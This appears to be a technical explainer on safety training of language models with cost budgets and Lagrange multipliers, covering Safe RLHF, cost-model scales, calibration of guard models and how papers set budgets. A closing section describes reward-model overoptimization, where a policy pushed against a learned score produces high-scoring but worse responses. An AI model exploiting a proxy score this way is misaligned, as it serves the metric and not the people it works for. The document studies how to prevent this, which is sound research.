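# Setting cost budgets and multiplier behavior in language model safety training

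## What are a cost budget and a multiplier, and how do they work together?

Safety training aims to make language models both helpful and harmless, but these aims often conflict. For example, a model that refuses every request is harmless but unhelpful. In one family of methods, developers train one network to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They then train the language model to maximize its helpfulness score while keeping its average harmfulness score at or below a chosen number, called the cost budget. To enforce the budget, training subtracts the harmfulness score, multiplied by a number called the Lagrange multiplier, from the helpfulness score. The multiplier goes up while the model is over budget and down while it is under.

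### Training from human feedback

These methods extend reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by recording which of two responses to the same prompt a person prefers, and use them to train a reward model. This network takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people would prefer. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning the rule that gives each possible response its probability.

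A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough against it produces responses that score well but read badly. Developers therefore add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the starting model, and a coefficient β sets how fast it grows.

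Most work in this literature updates the policy with one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network, the critic, to predict how well a response will score. It reinforces responses that score higher than predicted and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and instead samples several responses to the same prompt, comparing each one's score with the group's average. In both, a response's advantage is how far its score exceeds the prediction or average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens the KL penalty to PPO's clipping, though the penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed reference, while clipping keeps it close to its own recent version.

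### The constrained problem

Ordinary RLHF uses one score, but *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators ranked responses on each quality separately. The team then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. With a single ranking, each annotator would have to decide privately how to weigh the two. Annotators also agreed with one another more often on the separate questions (69% for helpfulness, 67% for safety) than on one combined preference (62%).

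Dai and colleagues' first safety condition required every response the model might give to score zero or less. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a condition on the average score. A model can therefore meet its budget even when many individual responses exceed the limit.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, state the resulting problem compactly:

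maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's response to it, r is the reward model's score, c is the cost model's score, and π_ref is the frozen starting model. E is the average over prompts and sampled responses, so E[c] is the expected cost. The budget is τ, which Dai and colleagues write as −d, so their d = 3 means a budget of −3. The budget can be negative because their cost scores can be positive or negative.

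The framework is older than language models. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of repeated choice, in which a controller observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds other quantities whose expected totals must stay within limits. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, gives the example of a single controller that aims for low delay, few losses and high throughput in a communication network. With a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response can count as one action, so the budget still applies but most of the mathematics for long sequences is unnecessary.

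### The Lagrangian

PPO and GRPO maximize a score. They have no slot for a side condition, so the condition has to go into the score, and the Lagrangian, a standard device from optimization theory, puts it there:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[c] − τ), with λ ≥ 0

The aim is to find the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without limit and the policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the original objective. This problem therefore has the same solution as the constrained one.

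When λ is fixed, the term λτ is a constant that the policy can't affect, so training the policy is ordinary RLHF with r − λc in place of r. Any existing RLHF code can do this, and the only new task is finding the right λ.

Solving for λ first and then the policy gives the right answer under Slater's condition, which requires that some policy achieve an expected cost strictly below τ. Chittepu and colleagues assume this condition, as does nearly everyone who proves theorems in this area. The guarantee also assumes an idealized search over all possible response distributions. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that a neural network can produce only some of those distributions, and that the problem is no longer convex when the search is over network weights. In practice, developers alternate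 small updates to the policy and λ, using the theory as a guide.

### The training loop

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The current model responds to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each response.
3. PPO or GRPO updates the language model on r − λc, with the KL penalty.
4. The training code averages the cost scores to get an estimate, ĉ, of the expected cost, and compares it with τ.
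5. The multiplier moves in proportion to the gap: λ ← λ + α(ĉ − τ), with any result below zero replaced by zero and any result above a cap λ_max replaced by the cap.

The step size α determines how much λ changes for a given gap between the average cost and the budget. With α = 0.1 and a budget of 0, an average cost of 1.5 raises λ by 0.15, and an average of −1.5 lowers it by the same amount. λ must not fall below zero, because a negative λ would reward the model for harm.

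Implementations of this rule differ in their details. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, uses it almost unchanged to train a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) with GRPO. Han's cost scores are probabilities. One budget limits help with harmful requests and another limits refusals of legitimate ones. Each budget is 0.10 and has its own multiplier, which is updated after every optimization step with α = 0.5 and a cap of 10. Dai and colleagues use PPO and update the logarithm of the multiplier, ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(ĉ − τ), so that λ can approach zero but always stays positive. They also divide the combined policy update by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't enlarge the whole step. Both methods take ĉ from a moving average because the mean of a single batch is noisy.

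### The multiplier as a price

A multiplier, λ, is an exchange rate between reward and cost. At λ = 0.5, a response with 2 more points of cost than another must have more than 1 extra point of reward to score higher overall. Chittepu and colleagues describe the best λ as a "shadow price for harmfulness". In economics, a shadow price is the value of one more unit of a scarce resource, which here is permitted cost.

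Chittepu and colleagues prove that if the policy fully readjusts to each new λ, raising λ never raises expected cost. This is why the update rule pushes in the right direction. When cost is over budget, the rule raises λ and cost tends to fall. When cost is under budget, the rule lowers λ, which gives the model more room to be helpful.

At the solution, λ · (E[c] − τ) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. Either the budget binds, meaning that expected cost equals τ, or the multiplier λ is zero. If the multiplier is zero, the budget has no effect on the result, because training without a safety limit would have produced a model that satisfies the budget.

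Han lists three places where the update can come to rest when λ is capped. The multiplier can settle between zero and the cap with measured cost at the budget, settle at zero with cost at or below the budget, or stick at the cap with cost at or above the budget. The third case is possible only because of the cap, and a multiplier in that position is called saturated. The cap then acts as a fixed penalty weight, and the budget no longer determines the outcome.

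### An example with two responses

Suppose a model can answer a borderline request in two ways. Full help has reward 4 and cost +2. Partial help has reward 2 and cost −2. The budget is 0, and for now there is no KL penalty.

If the model gives full help with probability p, its expected reward is 2 + 2p and its expected cost is 4p − 2. Reward grows with p, but the budget requires p ≤ 0.5, so the best policy gives each answer half the time. Its expected reward is 3 and its expected cost is 0, although half of its responses have a cost of +2.

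The multiplier has to do this through the net scores, which are 4 − 2λ for full help and 2 + 2λ for partial help.

| λ | Net score, full help | Net score, partial help | Best response to this λ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | always full help | +2 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | always full help | +2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | any mixture | −2 to +2 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | always partial help | −2 |

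The right multiplier is 0.5, where both answers score 3. The model always gives full help when the multiplier is below 0.5 and never does when it is above.

The multiplier λ measures how much expected reward the model gains from one extra unit of budget. Raising the budget by one unit, to τ = 1, lets the model give full help 75% of the time and raises its expected reward by half a point, to 3.5, so λ is 0.5. With τ = 3, the model can always give full help and stay within budget, so λ falls to zero. With τ = −3, no mixture meets the budget because the lowest available cost is −2, so λ rises until it reaches its cap, or indefinitely if it has none.

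In the example, every mixture ties at λ = 0.5, including constant full help, which breaks the budget, so the correct multiplier alone does not determine the correct policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes this point with its own two-action problem and concludes that merging several rewards into one with the optimal multipliers "does not work" in general. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where no fixed weighting of the rewards teaches an agent to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, as it is required to do.

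Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier λ. They prove that if the policy always responds optimally to the current multiplier, the agent's behavior over the whole run meets the constraints and earns close to the best possible reward, even if no single policy along the way does. In the two-response case with α = 0.1, λ starts at 0, rises to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 as the model switches between always and never giving full help. The cost averages out to zero over time, but this doesn't help a developer who has to stop training and release one version of the model, because that version will either always or never give full help.

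A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual. Chittepu and colleagues show that, for a given λ, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β = 1, the share of full help is 60% at λ = 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.6, so a multiplier slightly off the right value does little damage. With β = 0.1, the shares at the same values of λ are 98%, 50% and 2%, and the switch is nearly as abrupt as with no penalty.

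### What the practitioner must supply

With this loop, developers don't have to choose the final weight on cost by hand, but they do have to set the budget τ, the starting value of λ, the step size α and, often, a cap. They also have to set β, as in ordinary RLHF. Dai and colleagues used τ = 0, a starting λ of 1, α = 0.01 and β = 0.1 in their first round of training.

According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, results are sensitive to both the starting value and the step size of λ. The agent may earn little reward if either is too high and may violate the constraint if they are low. The cap on λ has a theoretical motive as well as a practical one. Chittepu and colleagues search for λ only within a bounded interval because the best value may otherwise not be finite. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026)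 restricts λ in the same way when it applies the objective of Dai and colleagues to a small language model. None of these settings has a natural value, because the budget is measured on the cost model's scale and λ in reward per unit of that scale.

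## What does a number on a learned cost scale mean?

Annotators judge which of two responses is more harmful, and sometimes whether each response is safe, but they don't assign cost scores. Training finds scores that fit their judgments, so what a score means depends on which judgments the developers collected and how the training loss combines them.

### What comparisons determine

Most cost models build on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of annotators judging response y₁ more harmful than response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

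P(y₁ more harmful than y₂) = σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that minimize the pairwise loss

−E[log σ(c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l))]

where y_w is the response that the annotator judged more harmful and y_l is the other one.

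Now add a constant k(x) to every score, with a different constant for each prompt if you like. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

[c(x, y_w) + k(x)] − [c(x, y_l) + k(x)] = c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l)

Adding k(x) to the cost of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the loss, but it raises the expected cost by the average of k(x) over the prompts. Two cost models can therefore fit the same comparisons equally well, even if one gives an expected cost of −4 and the other gives +40 for the same language model.

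Statisticians usually fix the additive constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires all the scores to sum to zero. One rule is enough when comparisons link all the items. A cost model would need a separate rule for every prompt, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts. Without one, the data don't constrain k(x), so the network's starting weights and the way it generalizes determine it.

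The gap between two scores measures how much annotators agree on the ranking, not how much more harmful one response is. The fitted gap is 3 whether 95% of annotators rank a rude joke as more harmful than a polite one or 95% rank bomb-making instructions as more harmful than an insult. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore treats scores trained this way as a ranking, with no link to absolute probability.

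Ordinary RLHF works well without a meaningful zero because the offset k(x) largely cancels out of the advantages in GRPO and PPO. It does not cancel in the multiplier update, so any constant in the cost scores directly affects λ.

### Converting a budget from one scale to another

Suppose a second cost model gives scores c′ = ac + b, with a > 0. It ranks every response exactly as the first one does. Its expected cost is aE[c] + b, so the condition E[c] ≤ τ holds exactly when

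E[c′] ≤ aτ + b

If the scores change from c to c′ = ac + b, with a > 0, the equivalent budget is τ′ = aτ + b. The penalty on the new scale is λ′(E[c′] − τ′) = λ′ · a(E[c] − τ), which equals the old penalty when λ′ = λ/a. Adding a constant to the scores therefore changes only the budget, while rescaling them also changes the multiplier.

The other settings need converting too. On the stretched scale, each gap between cost and budget is a times as large, but the multiplier should move only 1/a times as far, so the equivalent step size is α/a². The cap becomes λ_max/a. If a = 2 and b = 1, a budget of −3 becomes −5, a multiplier of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and a step size of 0.1 becomes 0.025. Copying the budget and step size from a published run therefore doesn't reproduce that experiment if the cost model is different.

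The two-response example shows how a shift in costs can make a budget impossible to meet. Full help had a cost of +2 and partial help a cost of −2, and with a budget of 0 the best policy gave each half the time. Adding 3 to both costs makes them +5 and +1. If the budget stays at 0 and the model gives full help with probability p, its expected cost is 4p + 1. This is always at least 1, so no policy meets the budget. The multiplier rises to its cap, and if the cap is above 0.5, the model ends up always giving partial help.

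Subtracting 3 from the original costs has the opposite effect. The costs become −1 and −5, so the model can always give full help within the budget, and the multiplier falls to zero. The gap between the two responses is 4 in all three versions, so each predicts that annotators will rank full help as more harmful 98% of the time. Comparison data therefore can't distinguish the three versions. The even split returns only if the budget shifts with the costs, by +3 in one case and −3 in the other.

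### How Safe RLHF sets the zero

Dai and colleagues fix the zero by collecting safety labels as well as comparisons. Their annotators mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(c_w − c_l) − log σ(s_w c_w) − log σ(s_l c_l) + μ · (average of c²)

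and training averages this over the dataset. Its parts do different jobs:

- **The comparison term**, −log σ(c_w − c_l), is the pairwise loss from before. It spreads responses out in order of harmfulness.
- **The label terms** are small when a harmful response has a positive score and a safe one has a negative score. For a safe response, the term is 0.05 at a score of −3, 0.69 at 0 and 3.05 at +3.
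- **The regularizer**, μ times the average squared score, pulls all scores toward zero. Dai and colleagues added it to stabilize training and help the model generalize. They set μ to 0 in the first round and to 0.01 in the next two.

Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with a "virtual response", y₀, that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labeling a response with cost c as harmful means judging it worse than y₀, and the probability of that judgment is σ(c − 0) = σ(c). Labeling it safe means judging y₀ worse, with probability σ(0 − c) = σ(−c). Nobody has to write y₀, because the label gives the result of the comparison.

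Every prompt now has the same reference point, so adding a constant to the scores changes the loss. Zero now approximately separates responses that annotators call safe from those they call harmful. The separation is approximate because annotators disagree and the network makes mistakes on new responses.

The distance from zero is harder to interpret. If the loss had only the label terms, the best score for a response would be the log-odds of a harmful label, and σ(c) would be the probability that an annotator calls the response harmful. But the comparison term is smallest when the gap between two scores equals the log-odds that one response is ranked worse than the other, so training on both kinds of term produces scores that compromise between the two targets.

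The regularizer also shifts the scores. Suppose all annotators label two responses safe and rank them in either order equally often. This loss is then smallest when both responses score about −3.4 with μ = 0.01, −1.6 with μ = 0.1, or −5.2 with μ = 0.001. With μ = 0 there is no minimum, and the scores can keep falling for as long as training continues. A score of −3 could therefore be close to the lowest a plainly safe response gets, or well above it, depending on μ, a minor training setting.

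Dai and colleagues tried dropping the comparisons and using labels alone, with a safety classifier's raw output as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less than with both. They conclude that the comparisons determine the direction of training and the labels determine when to raise or lower the multiplier.

### Average cost and harm rate

Even when zero correctly separates harmless from harmful responses, the mean score doesn't show how often the model does harm. A model that scores −5 on 90% of its responses and +5 on the harmful 10% has a mean of −4, the same as a model that scores −4 on every response and is never harmful.

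Applying the sigmoid to the mean cost doesn't generally give the harm rate. For example, a mean of −3 gives σ(−3), or about 4.7%, but the harm rate may be different. This is because the sigmoid is curved, so the sigmoid of an average generally differs from the average of the sigmoids.

| Scores | Mean score | Share above zero | Sigmoid of the mean | Mean of the sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All −4 | −4 | 0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
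| 90% at −5, 10% at +5 | −4 | 10% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| All −3 | −3 | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 80% at −5, 20% at +5 | −3 | 20% | 4.7% | 20.4% |

The last column is the better estimate, but it is a harm rate only if σ(c) is accurate for each response. The comparison term and the regularizer both make it less accurate.

A mean score limits the share of responses above zero if scores can't fall below some minimum. If the minimum is −5, a mean of −4 allows just under 20% of responses to score above zero. If the minimum is −10, it allows just under 60%, because each very low score can offset more high ones. A cost model that gives harmless responses extremely low scores therefore makes the same budget looser.

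The choice of prompts matters for the same reason. Dai and colleagues trained on a mixture that included prompts unrelated to safety. Suppose a model's average cost is +2 on dangerous requests and −8 on ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, its expected cost is −3. Adding more ordinary prompts would lower it further, even if the model's responses to dangerous requests stayed the same.

### Accuracy over three rounds

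Dai and colleagues evaluated their cost models with two metrics. Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the response that annotators judged more harmful has the higher score. Safety classification accuracy is the share of responses whose score falls on the correct side of zero.

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Safety classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
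| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

Guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly. Some of the ranking errors probably reflect disagreement among the annotators. Classification accuracy matters more for the budget because it tests the zero point. About one response in 23 fell on the wrong side of zero in the first round, and about one in seven did in the later rounds. Neither measure tests whether the size of a score, such as −3, matches how safe the response is.

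The same score may also mean different things in different rounds. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model each round, using responses from their latest language model. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, and they switched on the regularizer. Any of these changes could have shifted the scale, and they may also explain the drop in classification accuracy, though the team did not test them separately. Dai and colleagues set a budget of −3 in both of the later rounds, but they measured it with a different cost model each time.

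The unified cost model was trained on equal amounts of data from all three rounds and used only to compare models across them. On its scale, responses from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, split almost evenly around zero. Human annotators labeled 53% of that model's responses harmful, so zero was roughly the right dividing line between its harmful and harmless responses.

### The Certifiable Safe RLHF critique

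In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that this cost model is badly flawed because comparisons overwhelm the safety labels and the model reacts to alarming words instead of the meaning of a response.

They argue against comparisons because comparisons can outnumber labels. K responses to one prompt produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but need only K labels. In their example, one very safe response scores −0.9, and annotators always judge another safe response slightly more harmful. They calculate that with about five responses, the loss is smallest when the other safe response scores +0.1, which is on the unsafe side.

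But the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down counts both responses' labels again in every pair, so a response that appears in ten comparisons has ten label terms. With those weights, the loss is lowest where σ(c) = σ(−0.9 − c), which gives c = −0.45. Such comparisons can't raise the score above zero, however many there are, but they do make a safe response look less safe than its label alone would, which is a milder problem. Another numerical example in Pandit and colleagues' paper puts the safe response first in the pair, where Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one. In the correct order, the loss is about 0.4, not the 12.2 they report.

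The empirical evidence about words includes two cost models' scores for the same three responses. The Safe RLHF cost model gives 0.586 to a list of ways of "killing time" at an airport, 0.598 to an account of how forensic laboratories detect poison, and 0.985 to a refusal to suggest a place to commit a murder. The cost model that Pandit and colleagues trained gives them 0.018, 0.02 and 0.076, respectively.

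Their alternative uses only labels. They took Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model that already had some safety training, and retrained its last six layers on 2,500 prompt–response pairs. Annotators had marked each pair safe or unsafe, counting anything that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose. A sigmoid keeps the model's score between 0 and 1. The model was 98% accurate on 48 held-out examples.

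Pandit and colleagues then compared the two cost models on three larger sets. The first is 1,000 prompts from their own test data. The second is XSTest, a public benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. In the table, the responses to these two sets come from the Safe RLHF language model. The third set is 1,000 examples sampled from the Safe RLHF test data. For this set, they retrained their cost model on the Safe RLHF training data.

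| Test | Count | Safe RLHF cost model | Label-trained cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 1,000 prompts | Responses it marked safe | 94 | 786 |
| Own 1,000 prompts | Of those, safe according to human experts | 86 | 714 |
| XSTest, 250 harmless prompts | Correct | 18 | 225 |
| XSTest, 200 harmful prompts | Correct | 14 | 187 |
| Safe RLHF data, 466 safe responses | Correct | 44 | 444 |
| Safe RLHF data, 534 unsafe responses | Correct | 534 | 526 |

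When either model marked a response safe, human experts agreed about 91% of the time, but the Safe RLHF model hardly ever marked one safe. Its overall accuracy on the Safe RLHF data was 57.8%, compared with 97.0% for the label-trained model.

That 57.8% is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own test data. On this set, the model caught every unsafe response but also flagged most of the safe ones. A misplaced cut-off would produce this pattern even if the model ranked responses perfectly. Pandit and colleagues print Safe RLHF scores only between 0 and 1, although the raw scores extend well below zero, and they state neither the conversion nor the cut-off they used. They also report no measure of ranking, which would have helped show whether the problem was the cut-off or the model. Their counts are good evidence that the scores, as they used them,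 were too high for safe responses. The evidence about keywords is weak, because a proper test would change a response's wording while keeping its meaning fixed.

A training experiment provides better evidence that the new cost model is more useful. Replacing only the cost model in Safe RLHF, with the adjustable multiplier kept, raised the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe from 64.0% to 75.3% on the team's own prompts. On JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training, the share rose from 57.0% to 71.0%. The experiment doesn't show that removing comparisons caused the gain, since the two cost models differ in starting network and training data as well as loss, and Dai and colleagues got worse results when they used labels alone.

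### Calibration and drift

A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the responses it scores at 0.2 are harmful. A scorer can be accurate and rank responses well without being calibrated. Han shows this by raising one scorer's harm probabilities to a power, which keeps the responses in the same order but changes the average score. The average rises from 0.16 to 0.46 with a power of 0.3 and falls to 0.05 with a power of 3.

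Existing safety classifiers show the same separation without any tampering. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 guard models, which label prompts or responses safe or unsafe, on seven datasets. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the observed frequency. Average error ranged from 0.09, for the team's own model, to 0.26.

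ShieldGemma 2B, a guard model from Google, scored 0.91 on responses from the Safe RLHF dataset, using a ranking measure for which 1 is perfect. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, however, its F1 score, which reflects both missed harmful responses and false alarms, was only 0.26. The model ranked the responses well, but its scores were at the wrong level for that cut-off. This combination could explain the results of Pandit and colleagues.

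Calibration also varies with the data. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had a calibration error of 0.07 on the Safe RLHF dataset and 0.27 on BeaverTails, the dataset from which Dai and colleagues took their 14 harm categories. A developer who checked this scorer on one dataset would have learned little about its average on the other.

Lek and colleagues also found something close to the prompt-dependent constant k(x). They attached the same 250 safe responses first to safe prompts and then to unsafe prompts. With the unsafe prompts, the average probability that a response was unsafe rose by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard, 0.29 for WildGuard and 0.21 for Llama Guard 3. It rose by 0.02 or less for two guard models that use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. If a scorer rates safe responses as less safe when the prompt is unsafe, a larger share of dangerous prompts in training raises the measured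 cost even if the model handles all of them safely.

Label-trained classifiers have another drawback as cost models. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes their probabilities as "sparse/peaky", or bunched at the extremes. If two harmful responses both score 0.99, training gets little indication of which is worse. This may be why Dai and colleagues had poor results with a classifier's output. Some newer work makes calibration a goal from the start. *ProbGuard* (2026) presents a model that estimates risk from the opening of a response, and evaluates its estimates by calibration error and by the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

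Developers can also correct a scorer after training. They label a sample of responses and fit a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, often by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, one such curve may not be enough, because the right curve differs between kinds of prompt and goes out of date as reinforcement learning changes the responses.

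Han measured this drift while training a vision-language model. The scorer overstated refusals by 0.14 to 0.18 in every quarter of the run, so a single correction would have worked throughout, but its error on harm changed with the policy. It understated the harm rate by 0.24 early on, yet its average error over the whole run was −0.02, so a check on the pooled data would have missed the problem. Han therefore fitted the correction to responses from all stages of an earlier, unconstrained run. About 200 labels for each question reduced the average error to about 0.01. In a later run that used the corrected scores, Han compared them with labels for every training response, and the two stayed within 0.03 from step 20 onward.

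## How do published papers choose the budget, and what do they report?

A budget has meaning only on the scale of one cost model, so developers can't just copy a number from an earlier paper. Researchers have justified their budgets using the cost model's zero point, the starting model's cost, trial and error, a measure of quality, or a target rate of violations.

### Zero, then minus three

In the first round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues used a budget of 0, which is the boundary between safe and harmful responses on their cost model's scale. They describe the budget as a way to control how likely harmful responses are.

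Dai and colleagues used −3 in the second and third rounds. They list it in a table of training settings, in the row "threshold (−d)", but don't say why they chose it or why they kept it for the third round.

Some tightening makes sense, because an average score of zero allows many harmful responses. How much is enough depends on how widely the scores spread. If they follow a bell curve with an average of −3, about 2% of responses score above zero when the standard deviation is 1.5, 16% when it is 3, and 31% when it is 6. Dai and colleagues plot their scores but don't report the spread as a number, so readers can't convert an average of −3 into a harm rate.

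Annotators labeled 2.45% of the final model's responses harmful, compared with 53.08% for the starting model. This is good evidence for the three rounds as a whole, but not for the budget of −3, because the team also changed the prompts, the cost model and several training settings between rounds. The team compared seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, but reported no comparison of budgets.

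A tighter budget also makes the multiplier move faster at first. If the average cost is 0 and λ is 1, a budget of 0 leaves λ unchanged. Dai and colleagues' update rule raises λ by about 13% in one update with the third round's budget of −3 and step size of 0.04.

### Budgets relative to the starting model

Chittepu and colleagues used a budget of −4 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model of the same size. They based these budgets on each starting model's expected cost. Llama's was already low, so they thought a stricter budget was appropriate, while Qwen needed a looser one.

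This approach suits their cost models, which they trained on comparisons alone. The plain Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix a zero point, so the sign of a budget carries no information. But adding 10 to every score also raises the starting model's cost by 10, so a budget of "half a point below the starting model" requires the same improvement wherever the zero falls. How much improvement half a point represents still depends on the scale of the scores.

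However, a relative budget sets the amount of improvement, not the final level of harm, so a very harmful starting model could improve by half a point and remain very harmful. Chittepu and colleagues also don't give the starting models' costs as numbers, so readers can't work out how much improvement the budgets of −4 and 0.8 required. If each language model had its own cost model, the two budgets aren't comparable.

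Their method uses best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. To find λ, the team collected 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and searched for the value at which the expected cost would equal the budget. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of this data and used the 97.5th percentile of the results, in case users' prompts differed from the calibration prompts. This deliberately high λ pushes the cost slightly below the budget. At a budget of −4, the measured cost for Llama was −4.13.

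The paper justifies its budget of −4 with a sweep of eight budgets for Llama. Choosing responses by reward alone gives an average cost of −3.50, so any looser budget, such as Safe RLHF's −3, would have no effect. A budget of −5 is impossible to meet, which leaves a useful range less than 1.5 points wide.

### Trial and error

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) sets its cost budget to 1.495. Its method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without first training a reward model.

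In the theoretical part of their paper, Du and colleagues set the budget to 0 "for simplicity" and have annotators label sampled responses safe or unsafe during training. Collecting these labels is expensive, so in their experiments they used Dai and colleagues' unified cost model instead. They tried budgets of 1.4, 1.495, 1.5 and 1.6 and chose 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

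This budget is on the harmful side of zero. If σ(c) gave the true probability of an unsafe label, as the theoretical part assumes, annotators would call a response with a cost of 1.495 unsafe 82% of the time. The unified model's scores aren't calibrated, so the real rate could be quite different, and the budget is hard to interpret as a safety standard.

In their sweep, Du and colleagues scored the four budgets on the same test set that they used to compare their method with others, which favors their method if those scores guided the choice of budget. They also report no repeated runs, although two of the budgets, 1.495 and 1.5, differ by only 0.005. The multiplier update uses an average of 128 cost scores. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 4, that average would have a standard error of about 0.35, or about 70 times the difference between the two budgets. Differences between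 runs at 1.495 and 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

The results in the paper don't clearly support the choice either. With the budget at 1.495, the model scored −3.05 for harmlessness and −9.96 for helpfulness. A version with λ fixed at 3 did better on both, scoring 10.60 and 0.14 respectively on the same test set with the same scoring models. These scores are hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' statement that adjusting the multiplier greatly improved on their fixed-λ model.

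Du and colleagues also compared methods that take a multiplier instead of a budget. They ran PeCAN with λ = 3.2, the setting that had worked best in its original paper. For SACPO, they list β/λ = 0.025 and β = 0.1, so λ = 4. Fixing the multiplier sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth and leaves the final cost open, while fixing the budget does the opposite. Readers can convert one into the other only if the paper also reports the measured cost.

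### The point where more reward stops helping

Training a model too hard to raise a learned score eventually makes its responses worse. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) sets its limits at the score where this begins, which it calls the proxy point, and trains the model to reach that score but not exceed it. The paper limits rewards rather than harm costs, but the same method could be used to choose a limit for either.

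The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Two scores served as rewards. METEOR measures how closely the line matches the real one, allowing for synonyms and different phrasing. The intent score uses a classifier to measure whether the line has the same purpose as the real one, such as asking a question or giving information. Because human ratings would have been expensive, the team averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety and treated the result as true quality.

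They found the limits as follows.

1. They trained models with PPO to maximize only the METEOR score or only the intent score, with no KL penalty.
2. They tracked quality during each run. It rose at first and then fell.
3. They plotted quality against both scores for all the runs together and fitted a smooth surface to the points, leaving out regions with little data.
4. They took the pair of scores at the highest point of the surface as the two limits.

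The third step is necessary because the two scores are correlated, so raising one tends to change the other. The highest point of the surface gave a different pair of limits than looking at each score separately, and these joint limits gave better results. The highest point is only a prediction, though, and no run necessarily reached it.

The team then trained new models with these limits. The best version minimized KL divergence from the starting model while requiring both scores to equal their limits. This requires a multiplier that can go negative, so that it can pull a score back down after the score passes its limit. A cost budget doesn't require a negative multiplier, because a cost below the budget is fine. A second version required each score only to reach its limit. Its intent score kept rising past the limit, and its final quality was slightly lower.

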